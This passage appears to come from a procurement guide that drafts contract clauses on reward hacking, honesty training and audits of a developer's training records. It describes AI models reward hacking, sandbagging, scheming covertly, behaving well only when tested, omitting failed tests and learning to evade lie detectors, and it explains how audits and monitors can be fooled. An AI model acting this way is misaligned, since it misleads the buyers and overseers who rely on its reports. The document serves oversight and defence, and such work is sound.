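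The six questions can be answered for all four clauses, so the choice depends on how useful the answers are. The caps restrict training that may be harmless, and they can leave the agency with a worse agent. Disclosure takes little effort, but the agency would have little to compare a figure such as 85% with. The duty to find and repair is the best of the four because it targets the conduct that the experiments linked to wider misbehaviour, and a good developer should already be doing most of what it requires.

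A search for hacks would not catch every problem. It would have found nothing in the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, yet the model's habit of complying only when watched carried over to the two environments it had not trained on.

### A clause with a count

The contract needs to define "repair" as closing the loophole itself, because a developer might otherwise only lower the scores of the hacks that its detector flags. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

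> 1. A rewarded hack is an RL episode that earned at least half the maximum score by exploiting a fault in the environment or grader, or by a method that the task's instructions forbade. It counts even if the developer's prompt encouraged or excused it.
> 2. For each successor model, the vendor warrants that during RL the developer ran an automated search for rewarded hacks on at least 200 high-scoring episodes from every environment, or on all of them if there were fewer. The developer's staff read at least two of those episodes from each environment, starting with any that the search flagged.
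> 3. Where staff confirmed a rewarded hack, the developer either removed the environment or stopped training on it until the loophole was closed. Lowering the scores of flagged episodes does not close a loophole.
> 4. The vendor will ensure that the developer keeps complete copies of a random 1% of the successor's RL episodes. The assessor will read 1,000 high-scoring episodes drawn at random from these copies. The vendor is in breach if more than ten are rewarded hacks.
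> 5. For every Covered Model, the vendor will state the share of RL episodes that were outcome-based, the share that had more than 50 steps, the number of rewarded hacks that the developer confirmed, and the number of environments it repaired.
> 6. High-scoring means earning at least half the maximum score. Paragraphs 2 to 4 exclude up to 20 environments, listed in Schedule 5, that the developer built to study reward hacking.

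Only paragraph 5 applies to the agency's first model, because nobody can repair an environment after the run has finished, and the surviving episodes may not be representative. Paragraph 1 counts hacks under inoculation prompting because models trained that way still learn to hack, even if the hacking generalizes less.

If a successor has the same 10 million episodes, the 1% sample contains 100,000, of which about 40,000 are high-scoring. With 20 leaky environments and no repairs, 2% of high-scoring episodes are hacks, so the assessor would expect to find 20 in its sample of 1,000 high-scoring episodes, and the vendor would pass only about 1% of the time. If the developer had repaired 15 of those environments before the model learned to exploit them, about 20,000 hacks would remain across all 10 million episodes, or 0.5% of high-scoring episodes, and the vendor would fail about 1% of the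 time. If the assessor had drawn its 1,000 episodes from all scores, the vendor would have passed about four times in five without any repairs.

At 15 minutes an episode, the assessor's reading would take 250 hours and cost $37,500 at the hypothetical rate of $150 an hour. One reader could finish in just over six weeks, within the 60-day notice period for a new model. The developer's reading of 4,000 episodes would take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000, an expense it could spread over all its customers.

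The automated search does not have to be very good to find a loophole that the model uses constantly. If 160 of the 200 episodes from an environment are hacks, a detector that catches only one in ten will flag about 16. If only two are hacks, the same detector will miss both about 81% of the time. A developer that searches early and often has a better chance of finding a loophole before the model has learned much from it. Golechha and colleagues found that one of their models often hacked without mentioning it in its chain of thought, particularly when a penalty kept it close to its starting version, which is a reason for the search to cover actions as well as reasoning.

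The assessor will still meet borderline cases. If an agent copies a bug fix from a project's later history, the vendor may say that the instructions never forbade looking there. The parties can settle many of these disputes in advance by attaching a dozen example episodes to the contract, each marked as a hack or not, and can agree that the assessor's decision is final on the rest.

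## Clauses on honesty training

The duty to find and repair hacks keeps training from rewarding false reports. The agency may also want the developer to train the model to be truthful. It would learn little from a warranty that "the developer gave the model honesty training", because developers and researchers use "honesty training" for several methods, some of which leave the delivered model unchanged.

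### Training on a written rule

In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason from a written specification before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this method could reduce scheming. Their specification forbids covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task) and strategic deception. It also requires the model to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply.

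The researchers started with the released versions of o3 and o4-mini. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains the steps in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

1. The researchers put the specification in the prompt and had the model attempt a set of tasks.
2. They kept the attempts in which the model took no covert action and its reasoning referred to the specification.
3. They trained the model to imitate those attempts without the specification in the prompt, so that it had to absorb the rule.
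4. They ran RL on similar tasks, scoring only the model's actions.

Most of the tasks came with a rule that the model had to break to finish, so the right response was to decline and say why. A model could get full marks on these by refusing everything. The researchers therefore added near-identical tasks that the model could finish honestly.

They then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations that other researchers had built separately. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. On an OpenAI test made of realistic conversations, some of which tempt the model to claim it has solved a task when it hasn't, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. This test is closer to what the agency fears. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, and cautions that it measured the two results differently.

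The effect mostly persisted after more training. The researchers trained the model further with coding RL, using over 100 times as much computing power as the honesty training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of attempts in which it cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. A buyer should therefore ask what training came after the honesty training.

### What evaluation awareness does to these results

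A model that recognises an honesty test can pass it without being honest elsewhere. After the anti-scheming training, about 5% of attempts by o3 and o4-mini included a statement that the model was being tested, up from roughly 2% for o3. The rise from 2% to 20.6% mentioned earlier occurred in a separate, experimental period of ordinary RL without safety training.

The rate of covert actions by o3 fell by 12.6 percentage points, while the rate of its remarks about testing rose by about 3 points. Even if o3 behaved well in all of those extra cases only because of the test, they would explain only about a quarter of the fall. A rise of 18.6 points, like the one in the experimental run, could explain all of it. If a developer's honesty training coincided with a rise that large, the drop in covert actions would be very weak evidence of honesty.

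This calculation counts only awareness that the model put into words. The researchers also edited the model's reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24% to 18%. Other models may be less sensitive to such edits. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had at most small effects.

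The way the researchers counted covert actions is another possible weakness. They included a case only if a person had read the model's reasoning and found a clear intention to deceive, so deception would not count if the model had not written down its intention. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the figures. That would put o3 at about 26% before training and 0.8% after it, so this weakness alone does not explain the improvement.

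### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce a second output, the confession, after its main answer. In response to a system message, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

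Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that admitting a hack is usually easier than inventing a convincing denial. If a denial would fool the confession grader half the time, admitting the hack earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time.

OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to print false word counts after them. The grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and in the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

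A version of GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time, on average, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's definition seems to make this a share of all the tests, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 10% of the tests, a figure of 4.4% would mean that it did not confess in 44% of the tests in which it misbehaved. A contract that uses such a figure should define it as a share of the tests in which the model misbehaved.

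OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Barak and colleagues also found an apparent decline on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The model often admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it gave them on purpose to stay below a score that would have blocked its release. They add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what nobody thought to ask.

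Confessions could suit the agency well, because the agency could ask the agent after each job whether it ran the tests. But the agency needs a contractual right to make the request, since the vendor may control the system message.

### Training on honest answers

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared many techniques on five cases in which Claude models made statements they apparently knew were false. Two cases used an ordinary commercial model under pressure to lie. In the other three, the researchers had trained the model to lie or hide something. The best technique was to train the model on prompts that encourage deception, paired with honest answers. None of this training data came from the five cases.

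Honesty training raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when combined with prompts that encourage honesty. Extra training of any kind might make a model forget a lie it had learned, so the researchers also tried training on code and ordinary web text, which clearly had less effect. Honesty training did worst on models with a hidden goal, where only 36% of answers were honest. Asking a model to judge its own statements was already a good way to detect lies, and honesty training improved it only slightly.

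The researchers are unsure whether any of this is good enough for practical use. They also kept the models' reasoning off for most tests. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that reasoning consistently makes several families of models more honest, so scores with reasoning on are not comparable with scores with it off.

It is also hard to know whether a test has caught a lie, because a model may believe the false thing it says. *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that many models trained to lie for research do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Marks and Nanda (2026) avoided such models by studying Qwen3 models from China, which often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly.

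### Two methods that need extra wording

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights. The adapter is off while the main model works, so training it cannot change what the main model does. A vendor that used this method could therefore truthfully claim to have done honesty training and still deliver an agent whose reports were no more honest than before. The persona could still help an assessor question the model.

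A developer can also use a lie detector as a grader. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. The method reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from stored examples instead of its own new attempts, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting version. A clause that permits this method should state the share of lies the detector must catch.

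### Why proof of training is not proof of honesty

OpenAI explains that training against scheming may remove it or may teach the model to hide it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. The training records would probably look the same too, because the developer would have used the same examples and scores in either case.

Tests of o3 show how hard it can be to tell these outcomes apart. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version saved before safety training with the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They say the model may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or not to write such reasoning down. In a sandbagging test, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% in the earlier version to 10.8% in the released one.

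An audit that only counts lies could also miss a change in how successful they are. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents in simulated conversations with customers. Training aimed at honesty significantly reduced deception, but training in which a grader scored deception made the lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. These training experiments covered only a few open-weight models.

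A model can also mislead people without saying anything false, as researchers at Anthropic point out. If an agent reports the nine tests that passed and omits the one that failed, a lie detector that checks each statement may find nothing wrong.

### Process, result or both

For honesty, a process clause could require the developer to use a named method on a stated amount of data, and a result clause could require a score on an agreed honesty test. How each clause treats a vendor depends on what happened in training:

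| What happened | Process clause | Result clause | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training made the model honest | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The developer trained properly, but the model still misreports in tests | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The developer did no honesty training, and the model behaves well only in tests | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The developer trained properly, and the model learned to behave well only in tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |

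No combination of clauses catches the last case, but the agency should still ask for both. A good score is stronger evidence if the developer did training that could plausibly have produced it, and the training record is more convincing when the model also does well on a test the developer has not seen.

The obvious public test is *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy. In its results, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. But a developer can train on public test data, and Wang and colleagues say that some of their honesty training data resembles MASK, so a high score may reflect practice on similar questions. The vendor may also have no score. According to the newsletter post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, few newer frontier models had a reported score.

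The agency's best choice is a new set of tasks that resemble its own work. The tasks should give the agent an incentive to misreport but never instruct it to, because how often a model lies when instructed does not predict how it behaves under an incentive. In the simulated customer conversations, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied often when instructed but much less when it had only an incentive.

### How a token run satisfies the letter

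Suppose the contract says, "The developer trained the model by deliberative alignment on a written anti-scheming specification." The developer copies OpenAI's published specification, has the model attempt 200 similar tasks, and trains it briefly on the best 150 attempts. It then runs 10 million episodes of RL in which no grader scores honesty. The warranty is true, even though the honesty training used only 0.002% as many attempts as the later RL.

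A minimum number of training examples helps, but the developer could meet it with 10,000 rewordings of one question. The developer could also train only on impossible tasks, which might teach the model to refuse difficult work. The clause therefore needs a minimum variety of tasks, including some the model can finish honestly, and someone has to read a sample of the data. When Anthropic's researchers published their honesty training data, they accidentally linked a file in which every answer was dishonest. They do not believe they used it in their experiments, but it would have satisfied a clause that only set a minimum number of examples.

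### A clause with both parts

> 1. Honesty Training means training that changed a Covered Model's weights to make it report truthfully what it believes or has done. It excludes training a separate model or an add-on that is off when the Covered Model works for the buyer.
> 2. The vendor warrants that the developer gave each Covered Model the Honesty Training described in Schedule 6. For each method, Schedule 6 will state any written rules used, the number and source of the examples or episodes, how the developer selected or scored them, the dates, and all later RL.
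> 3. The Honesty Training used at least 10,000 different examples for the model to imitate, or at least 100,000 RL episodes. The examples or episodes covered at least 100 kinds of task, including tasks that the model could not finish honestly and similar tasks that it could. The assessor may read 200 examples or episodes chosen at random.
> 4. Before the buyer starts using a Covered Model, the assessor will test the version the buyer will use, with the same settings, on 500 tasks that the model cannot finish honestly and 100 similar tasks that it can. The assessor will write the tasks after the model's training has ended and will not show them to the developer.
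> 5. The vendor is in breach if the model misreports its work in more than 25 of the 500 tasks, or refuses more than ten of the 100. Leaving out a failure that a reasonable user would want to know about is a misreport.
> 6. If a saved version from just before the Honesty Training survives, the assessor will run the same tasks on it and report both versions' results, how often each mentioned being tested, and how well each could tell the tasks from real work when asked.
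> 7. The developer may use reasoning to select examples for Honesty Training if Schedule 6 says so.
> 8. If the developer trained the model to give an honest account of its work on request, the vendor will let the buyer request one after any task.

No research has established how much honesty training is enough, so the quantities are only reasonable starting points. Wang and colleagues built their data from about 10,000 prompts. The 100,000 episodes are 1% of the agency's 10 million, and the effects of the anti-scheming training mostly lasted through later RL that used over 100 times as much computing power. Reading 200 examples at five minutes each would take the assessor about 17 hours and cost $2,500 at the hypothetical rate of $150 an hour.

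A model that misreports in 3% of such tasks would fail the test less than 1% of the time, and a model that misreports in 8% would pass less than 1% of the time. A vendor may still think a 5% limit is too strict, given the 14.2% rate in OpenAI's realistic conversations. The parties could write 100 practice tasks together before signing, so the vendor could see how its model performs without seeing the real test.

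The comparison with the earlier version in paragraph 6 shows whether the training had an effect. If both versions misreport in 4% of the tasks, the training probably made little difference to this behaviour. The two awareness measures follow the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which looks for spontaneous mentions of testing and asks models to tell tests from real use. Spontaneous mentions alone are hard to interpret. The trade site Forkast reports that Apollo found them in 16% of samples for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but the newer model could be less aware of testing or just mention it less often.

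Writing the test after training has some precedent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now identifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training. It also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Paragraph 7 resolves a conflict with the earlier clause on reasoning, which bars the developer from using the model's reasoning to choose training episodes. Deliberative alignment does this when it keeps only attempts whose reasoning refers to the specification. Hobbhahn acknowledges that this puts some pressure on the chain of thought. If the agency allows it, the model's reasoning becomes weaker evidence of honesty, because the model has learned to write the kind of reasoning the developer selected. An agency that relies mainly on the developer's monitoring of reasoning might strike paragraph 7 and accept a vendor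 that uses only confessions or honest examples.

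## Audit rights over training records

The clauses so far depend on records that only the developer holds. The assessor needs working graders to test for false reports, stored grader inputs to check for reasoning, and a saved version of the model to measure what honesty training changed. If the developer deletes these, the warranties stay in force, but nobody can show that a warranty is false. The contract must therefore require the developer to keep these records and give the assessor access to them.

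### What the developer should keep

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Keep until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version of the grader code and prompts | What a grader could reward and what it could receive | Whether the developer ran that version | 3 years after final payment |
| Environment list, with dates and episode counts | How much each environment contributed | Whether the list is complete | 3 years after final payment |
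| Episode logs, with scores and grader inputs | What the model did and what it earned | What a different answer would have earned | 1 year after the contract ends |
| Configuration files (the settings of each run) | Which model a run started from and how it credited rewards to steps | Whether anyone overrode the settings by hand | 3 years after final payment |
| Saved model versions | How behaviour changed, and whether the listed runs join up | Which grader caused a change | 1 year after the contract ends |
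| Change approvals and bug reports | What staff knew about a fault, and when | Faults that nobody noticed | 3 years after final payment |

These records are much more useful if they refer to each other. If the developer revised each of the 2,000 graders three times during the run, there would be 8,000 versions, and the final code would not show how earlier versions scored episodes. Each episode log should identify the grader version that scored the episode.

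Change approvals are the best evidence for provisions that depend on what the vendor knew, such as the one that puts it in breach if it knew of a bad grader when it signed. A reviewer's comment reading "the model is gaming this one, fix after launch" would prove that the vendor knew. If a developer has no formal approvals, code reviews and bug reports serve the same purpose.

Storage is a weak reason to refuse most of this. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one saved version of a model with 405 billion weights at about 810 gigabytes, so 20 versions would take about 16 terabytes. If an episode averages 200 kilobytes of text, the text of all 10 million episodes takes 2 terabytes. Screenshots and copies of the files an agent worked on could take far more, so the 1% sample in the clause on reward hacks is a fair compromise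 for those.

### What federal contracts already allow

Ordinary commercial contracts rarely cover training records. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises buyers of AI tools to obtain audit rights over security and data processing, and to require openness about categories of training data and about model updates, but neither recommendation covers the graders used in training.

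US federal agencies start with slightly stronger audit rights. Their standard terms for commercial purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-5 Contract Terms and Conditions Required To Implement Statutes or Executive Orders* (2026), let the Comptroller General examine "directly pertinent records involving transactions related to this contract" until three years after final payment. The Comptroller General heads the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The right applies to most negotiated purchases above a threshold well below $30 million.

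This audit right would do little for a training clause. It belongs to Congress's auditor, so the agency that bought the model cannot use it. The wording suits invoices and timesheets, and a developer that trained one model for all its customers, before this contract existed, would argue that its graders have nothing to do with a transaction under the contract. The clause also does not require contractors to create or keep any record they do not keep in the ordinary course of business, unless a law requires it, so a developer that routinely deletes episode logs after a month would be complying. If the vendor is a reseller, the right may not reach the developer, since the vendor does not have to include the audit paragraph in its subcontracts.

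An alternative version, written for contracts funded by the 2009 economic stimulus, also covers subcontractors' records, extends access to inspectors general, and lets officials interview any officer or employee about transactions under the contract. A private buyer can cite it as evidence that a commercial purchase can include staff interviews.

In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, and agencies have adopted parts of the new text early. Since February 1, 2026, Department of Defense contracting officers have used the rewritten Part 12 for commercial purchases instead of the codified version, under the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) reports that the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation,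 proposed four rules on June 23 to begin making the changes formal. The FAR Council says it does not intend its plain-language edits to change existing requirements. The Comptroller General's right also rests on statute, so the rewrite is unlikely to remove it, but a federal agency should read the version its own contracting office attaches.

### An audit clause

The agency needs a right of its own that names the training records:

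> 1. The vendor will ensure that the developer keeps the records listed in Schedule 7 for the periods stated there, and deletes none of them while an audit or dispute is open.
> 2. The assessor may examine any record in Schedule 7, and any other record it needs to check that the schedules to this contract are true and complete. Neither the vendor nor the developer may refuse access because a record is a trade secret.
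> 3. The assessor may audit each Covered Model once on ten working days' notice, and again on two working days' notice if the buyer has written evidence of a breach.
> 4. The records may stay on the developer's premises or systems. The developer will provide search tools and enough computing power to run the graders. The assessor will choose every sample.
> 5. The assessor will tell the buyer whether the vendor met each training clause, the number and kind of any breaches, and the facts needed to prove them. It will keep everything else confidential.
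> 6. The assessor may interview up to 15 people who worked on the training, for up to an hour each, without their managers present. They may bring a lawyer.
> 7. Neither the vendor nor the developer will penalise anyone who reports a suspected breach of a training clause to the buyer, the assessor or a public authority and reasonably believes the report. No confidentiality agreement prevents such a report. The developer will tell its training staff about this paragraph every year, and any of them may enforce it.
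> 8. The buyer will pay for the assessor's time, and the vendor will repay the buyer if the audit finds a breach. The developer will pay for its own staff's time, up to 100 hours an audit.
> 9. If the developer cannot produce a record that the assessor has sampled, that record counts as a failure.
> 10. During the training of each successor model, the developer will send the assessor a hash covering each week's records within seven days of the end of that week.

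A vendor will find paragraph 2 the hardest to accept, but paragraphs 4 and 5 make it tolerable because the records can stay in the developer's building and the agency never holds a document that a freedom of information request could reach. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which only some members of the audit team see it, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The contract needs separate terms on how the assessor is appointed and what the assessor may publish.

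Paragraph 7 matters because a person may know about a breach that the records do not show. The federal terms require contractors to include two whistleblowing clauses in their subcontracts. One protects contractors' employees who report certain wrongdoing, such as gross mismanagement of a federal contract, but does not apply to contracts of the Department of Defense, NASA or the Coast Guard. The other forbids confidentiality agreements that stop staff reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators. An engineer who notices that a grader received reasoning may not know whether that counts as such wrongdoing, or as waste, fraud or abuse, so the agency's clause refers directly to breaches of the training clauses.

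Without paragraph 9, deleting an awkward log would be safer than keeping it. Under the clause on false reports, the vendor fails if more than four of 200 sampled graders are bad, or if the developer has lost five of them. A vendor may fairly ask for an allowance for accidental loss, which the parties should state as a number.

For the agency's first model, the clause can preserve only the training records that still exist when the contract is signed. If another company trained the model, that company's separate agreement with the buyer has to give the assessor access.

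### How many records to check

The assessor cannot read 10 million episodes, so the agency has to decide how many to sample. The earlier clause allowed a small number of reward hacks, which had to be counted. Where a single bad episode would prove a breach, the sample size depends on the chance the agency wants of finding at least one.

If a share *p* of episodes is bad, a random sample of *n* episodes misses every bad one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% are bad, an assessor needs to read 299 episodes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. When 0.1% are bad, the assessor needs to read 2,995. These figures assume that the assessor recognises every bad episode they read. An assessor who recognises only half of them needs to read 598 episodes in the 1% case.

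Finding no bad episodes in a sample of 299 does not show that the run had none. If 1% of the agency's episodes, or 100,000, were bad, about one in 20 samples of that size would still contain none of them.

Training faults are rarely spread evenly, because they usually come from a particular grader. Suppose there are 2,000 environments, each with its own grader, and 2 of the graders are faulty, so that every episode they scored is bad. An assessor that checks 300 environments at random will miss both faulty graders 72% of the time. It would have to check 1,553 environments for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

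The next table compares four ways to spend the assessor's time, at 15 minutes an episode and the hypothetical rate of $150 an hour:

| What the assessor reads | Chance of finding a fault in 1% of episodes, spread evenly | Chance of finding a fault in every episode of 2 environments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 random episodes | 95% | 26% | $11,200 |
| One episode from each of 300 environments | 95% | 28% | $11,250 |
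| 2,995 random episodes | Nearly 100% | 95% | $112,300 |
| One episode from each of the 2,000 environments | Nearly 100% | 100% | $75,000 |

Reading one episode from every environment takes less work than reading the large random sample and is more effective, but it can miss intermittent faults. If the two graders each err on a fifth of their episodes, reading one episode from each finds the fault only 36% of the time.

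Some checks, such as the replacement test for reasoning, need no sampling because a script can run them on all 2,000 graders. The assessor should save its reading time for questions that need judgement, such as whether a grader rewards a plausible excuse.

The assessor should also prioritize environments where faults are likely, such as those with bug reports or a sudden jump in scores, which may mean that the model found a loophole. A targeted search finds faults faster than a random one, but it gives little evidence about the environments it skipped, so the assessor needs a random search too.

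An audit takes 600 hours, with 500 for reading, 15 for interviews and 85 for scripts and other checks, and costs $90,000. Two people could finish it within the 60-day notice period for a new model. Auditing all three models would cost $270,000, or 0.9% of the contract price.

### Records that are hard to alter

The sampling arithmetic doesn't hold if the developer can change the records after it learns which ones the assessor wants. With ten days' notice and a list of 300 environments, it could alter the logs for all of them. The hashes in paragraph 10 prevent this because the developer commits to its records before the assessor draws the sample.

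A single hash can cover any number of records. The developer hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one short code remains. It gives that code to the assessor, or publishes it, without disclosing the records. When the assessor later asks for one of 10 million records, the developer supplies that record and 24 other hashes, which are enough to recalculate the code. If anyone has changed a character of the record, the result will not match the original code.

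Hashing records costs almost nothing and works at any scale, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files produce the same hash under a modern algorithm. But a hash does not show that a record was true. A developer could keep two sets of logs and hash the sanitized one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out the same weakness in hashes of the training computation, because without an independent witness a trainer could fabricate consistent records of computations that never took place. Weekly hashing deadlines make this harder, since the developer would have to invent convincing logs during training, before it knew what anyone would ask.

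### Runs left off the list

If the developer also trained the model on 200 environments whose graders read the chain of thought, and left those environments off the list, the assessor could read all 10 million listed episodes and find nothing wrong. A sample drawn from the list, however large, cannot include an unlisted run.

To find a run missing from Schedule 3, the assessor has to compare the schedule with evidence that the developer produced for other purposes. One source is the log kept by the system that assigns chips to jobs. If the listed RL runs account for 1 million chip-hours and the log shows 1.1 million for the same model, the developer has to explain the other 100,000. The gap is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a run was left out, because failed experiments also use a lot of computing. The assessor can also check invoices from suppliers of RL environments,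 and can ask several engineers separately to name every run that changed the model, then compare their answers with Schedule 3.

The assessor can make a stronger check by comparing hashes of the model's weights. The weights at the end of each listed run should have the same hash as those at the start of the next. If the developer left out a run between them, the hashes won't match. The developer could hide this by presenting the weights from the end of the secret run as the result of a listed one. To catch that, the assessor would have to repeat the listed training from one saved version of the weights and see whether it produces the next saved version.

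Neither check would find a secret run on a different model whose output the developer then used as training data. The list of models in Schedule 3 covers that case only if the developer compiled it honestly.

Designers of arms-control-style agreements on AI have faced the same problem and rely on equipment the developer does not control. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network between a data centre's machines and record the traffic. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes ways to show that a data centre is not doing frontier training without revealing what it is doing. A treaty might secure that kind of access, but a single customer almost certainly could not.

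Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and say the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, the agency has to rely on the vendor's warranty that Schedule 3 is complete, and on the chance that someone who knows of an omission will report it.

### Repeating parts of the training

In proof of learning, a method proposed in 2021, the trainer saves its model at intervals, together with the data and settings it used. The verifier repeats the training for some of those intervals and checks that each result is close to the next saved version.

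The word "close" leaves room for forgery. Chips do the same sums in slightly different orders and round the results differently, so an honest repeat rarely matches exactly. The verifier has to accept small differences, so a forger could invent saved versions that fall within the allowance. *OVIG* (2026), a later proposal for checking training, cites a 2023 paper called *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*.

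Developers can now remove much of that leeway. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that settings that force identical results on every run slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. Some methods of splitting larger models across chips still produce varying results, or become much slower when forced to produce identical ones.

Because the model's attempts in RL involve chance, the assessor would recalculate the changes to the weights from the logged episodes and their scores rather than repeat the episodes. That requires every episode from the chosen interval, which is a good reason to keep the text of all 10 million. It also requires the running averages that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next, so the developer should save those with each version. If 20 saved versions divide the run evenly, recalculating one interval covers about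 5% of the updates and has about a 5% chance of catching a secret run hidden in a single interval.

A record of every update would do better. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe software that runs beside the training program and writes one:

1. For each update, it records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the data. The fingerprint is a calculation that reduces the weights to far fewer numbers.
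2. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next.
3. It repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks that each gives the recorded result.

Liu and Sharma tested this check on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The check almost always detected training data that had been swapped, added or removed in amounts that other research has found sufficient to poison a model. An older statistical method, which relies on models briefly memorising what they have just seen, often missed added data. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the check caught every altered model they report.

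The same arithmetic applies to repeating 1% of updates as to sampling episodes. If a bad update can be detected only by repeating it, the software has a 95% chance of catching at least one when there are 299 bad updates. With 20, it has an 82% chance of missing them all. The RL that taught Kimi K2.6 to comply only when watched lasted 20 steps, so a buyer worried about that kind of training should ask for a much higher share of updates to be repeated.

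The method also assumes that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify the recording software, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma hide the software's secret keys by scrambling its code, but cryptographers have broken published schemes of this kind before. Their design also allows for a mathematical proof in place of the scrambled code, though this is slower.

The method was designed for training on text and has not been shown to work for RL. It should extend to RL, since it can record any update that depends only on that update's inputs. It would then show that the model learned from a particular set of scored episodes, but not that the grader named in the schedule gave those scores, so the assessor would still need the grader's inputs and code.

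### Proving training without disclosing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. To prove that it computed a training step correctly, the developer rewrites the calculation as a very long list of equations and produces a short proof that the developer has numbers satisfying all of them. The assessor can check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the weights or the data.

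Making the proof is slow and expensive. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system called Kaizen that took 882 seconds to prove one update of an image model with 10 million weights, and another that took 100 hours on a model with 41,000. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports proofs for much larger language models, with 3 to 13 billion weights, using a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on. Proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving $100,000 worth of training would cost about $100 million, over three times the agency's whole contract.

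Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving a model's test score instead. The developer commits to a model by sending a code that fixes its weights, the assessor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scored. By adding up measurements of the main operations, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The proof ties a test result to one exact set of weights, which would stop a developer answering the assessor's questions with a better-behaved model than the one it sells, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

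Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of large training runs are feasible if they cover only small, randomly chosen pieces. The developer would publish hashes as it trains, and network taps would record traffic between machines. The developer would then repeat a chosen step on ordinary chips and prove that the result matches both the hashes and the recorded traffic. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. The proposal is still a design, with 13 open problems, and does not yet cover RL. They think a working demonstration would take about 36 months, which is about when the agency's three-year contract would end.

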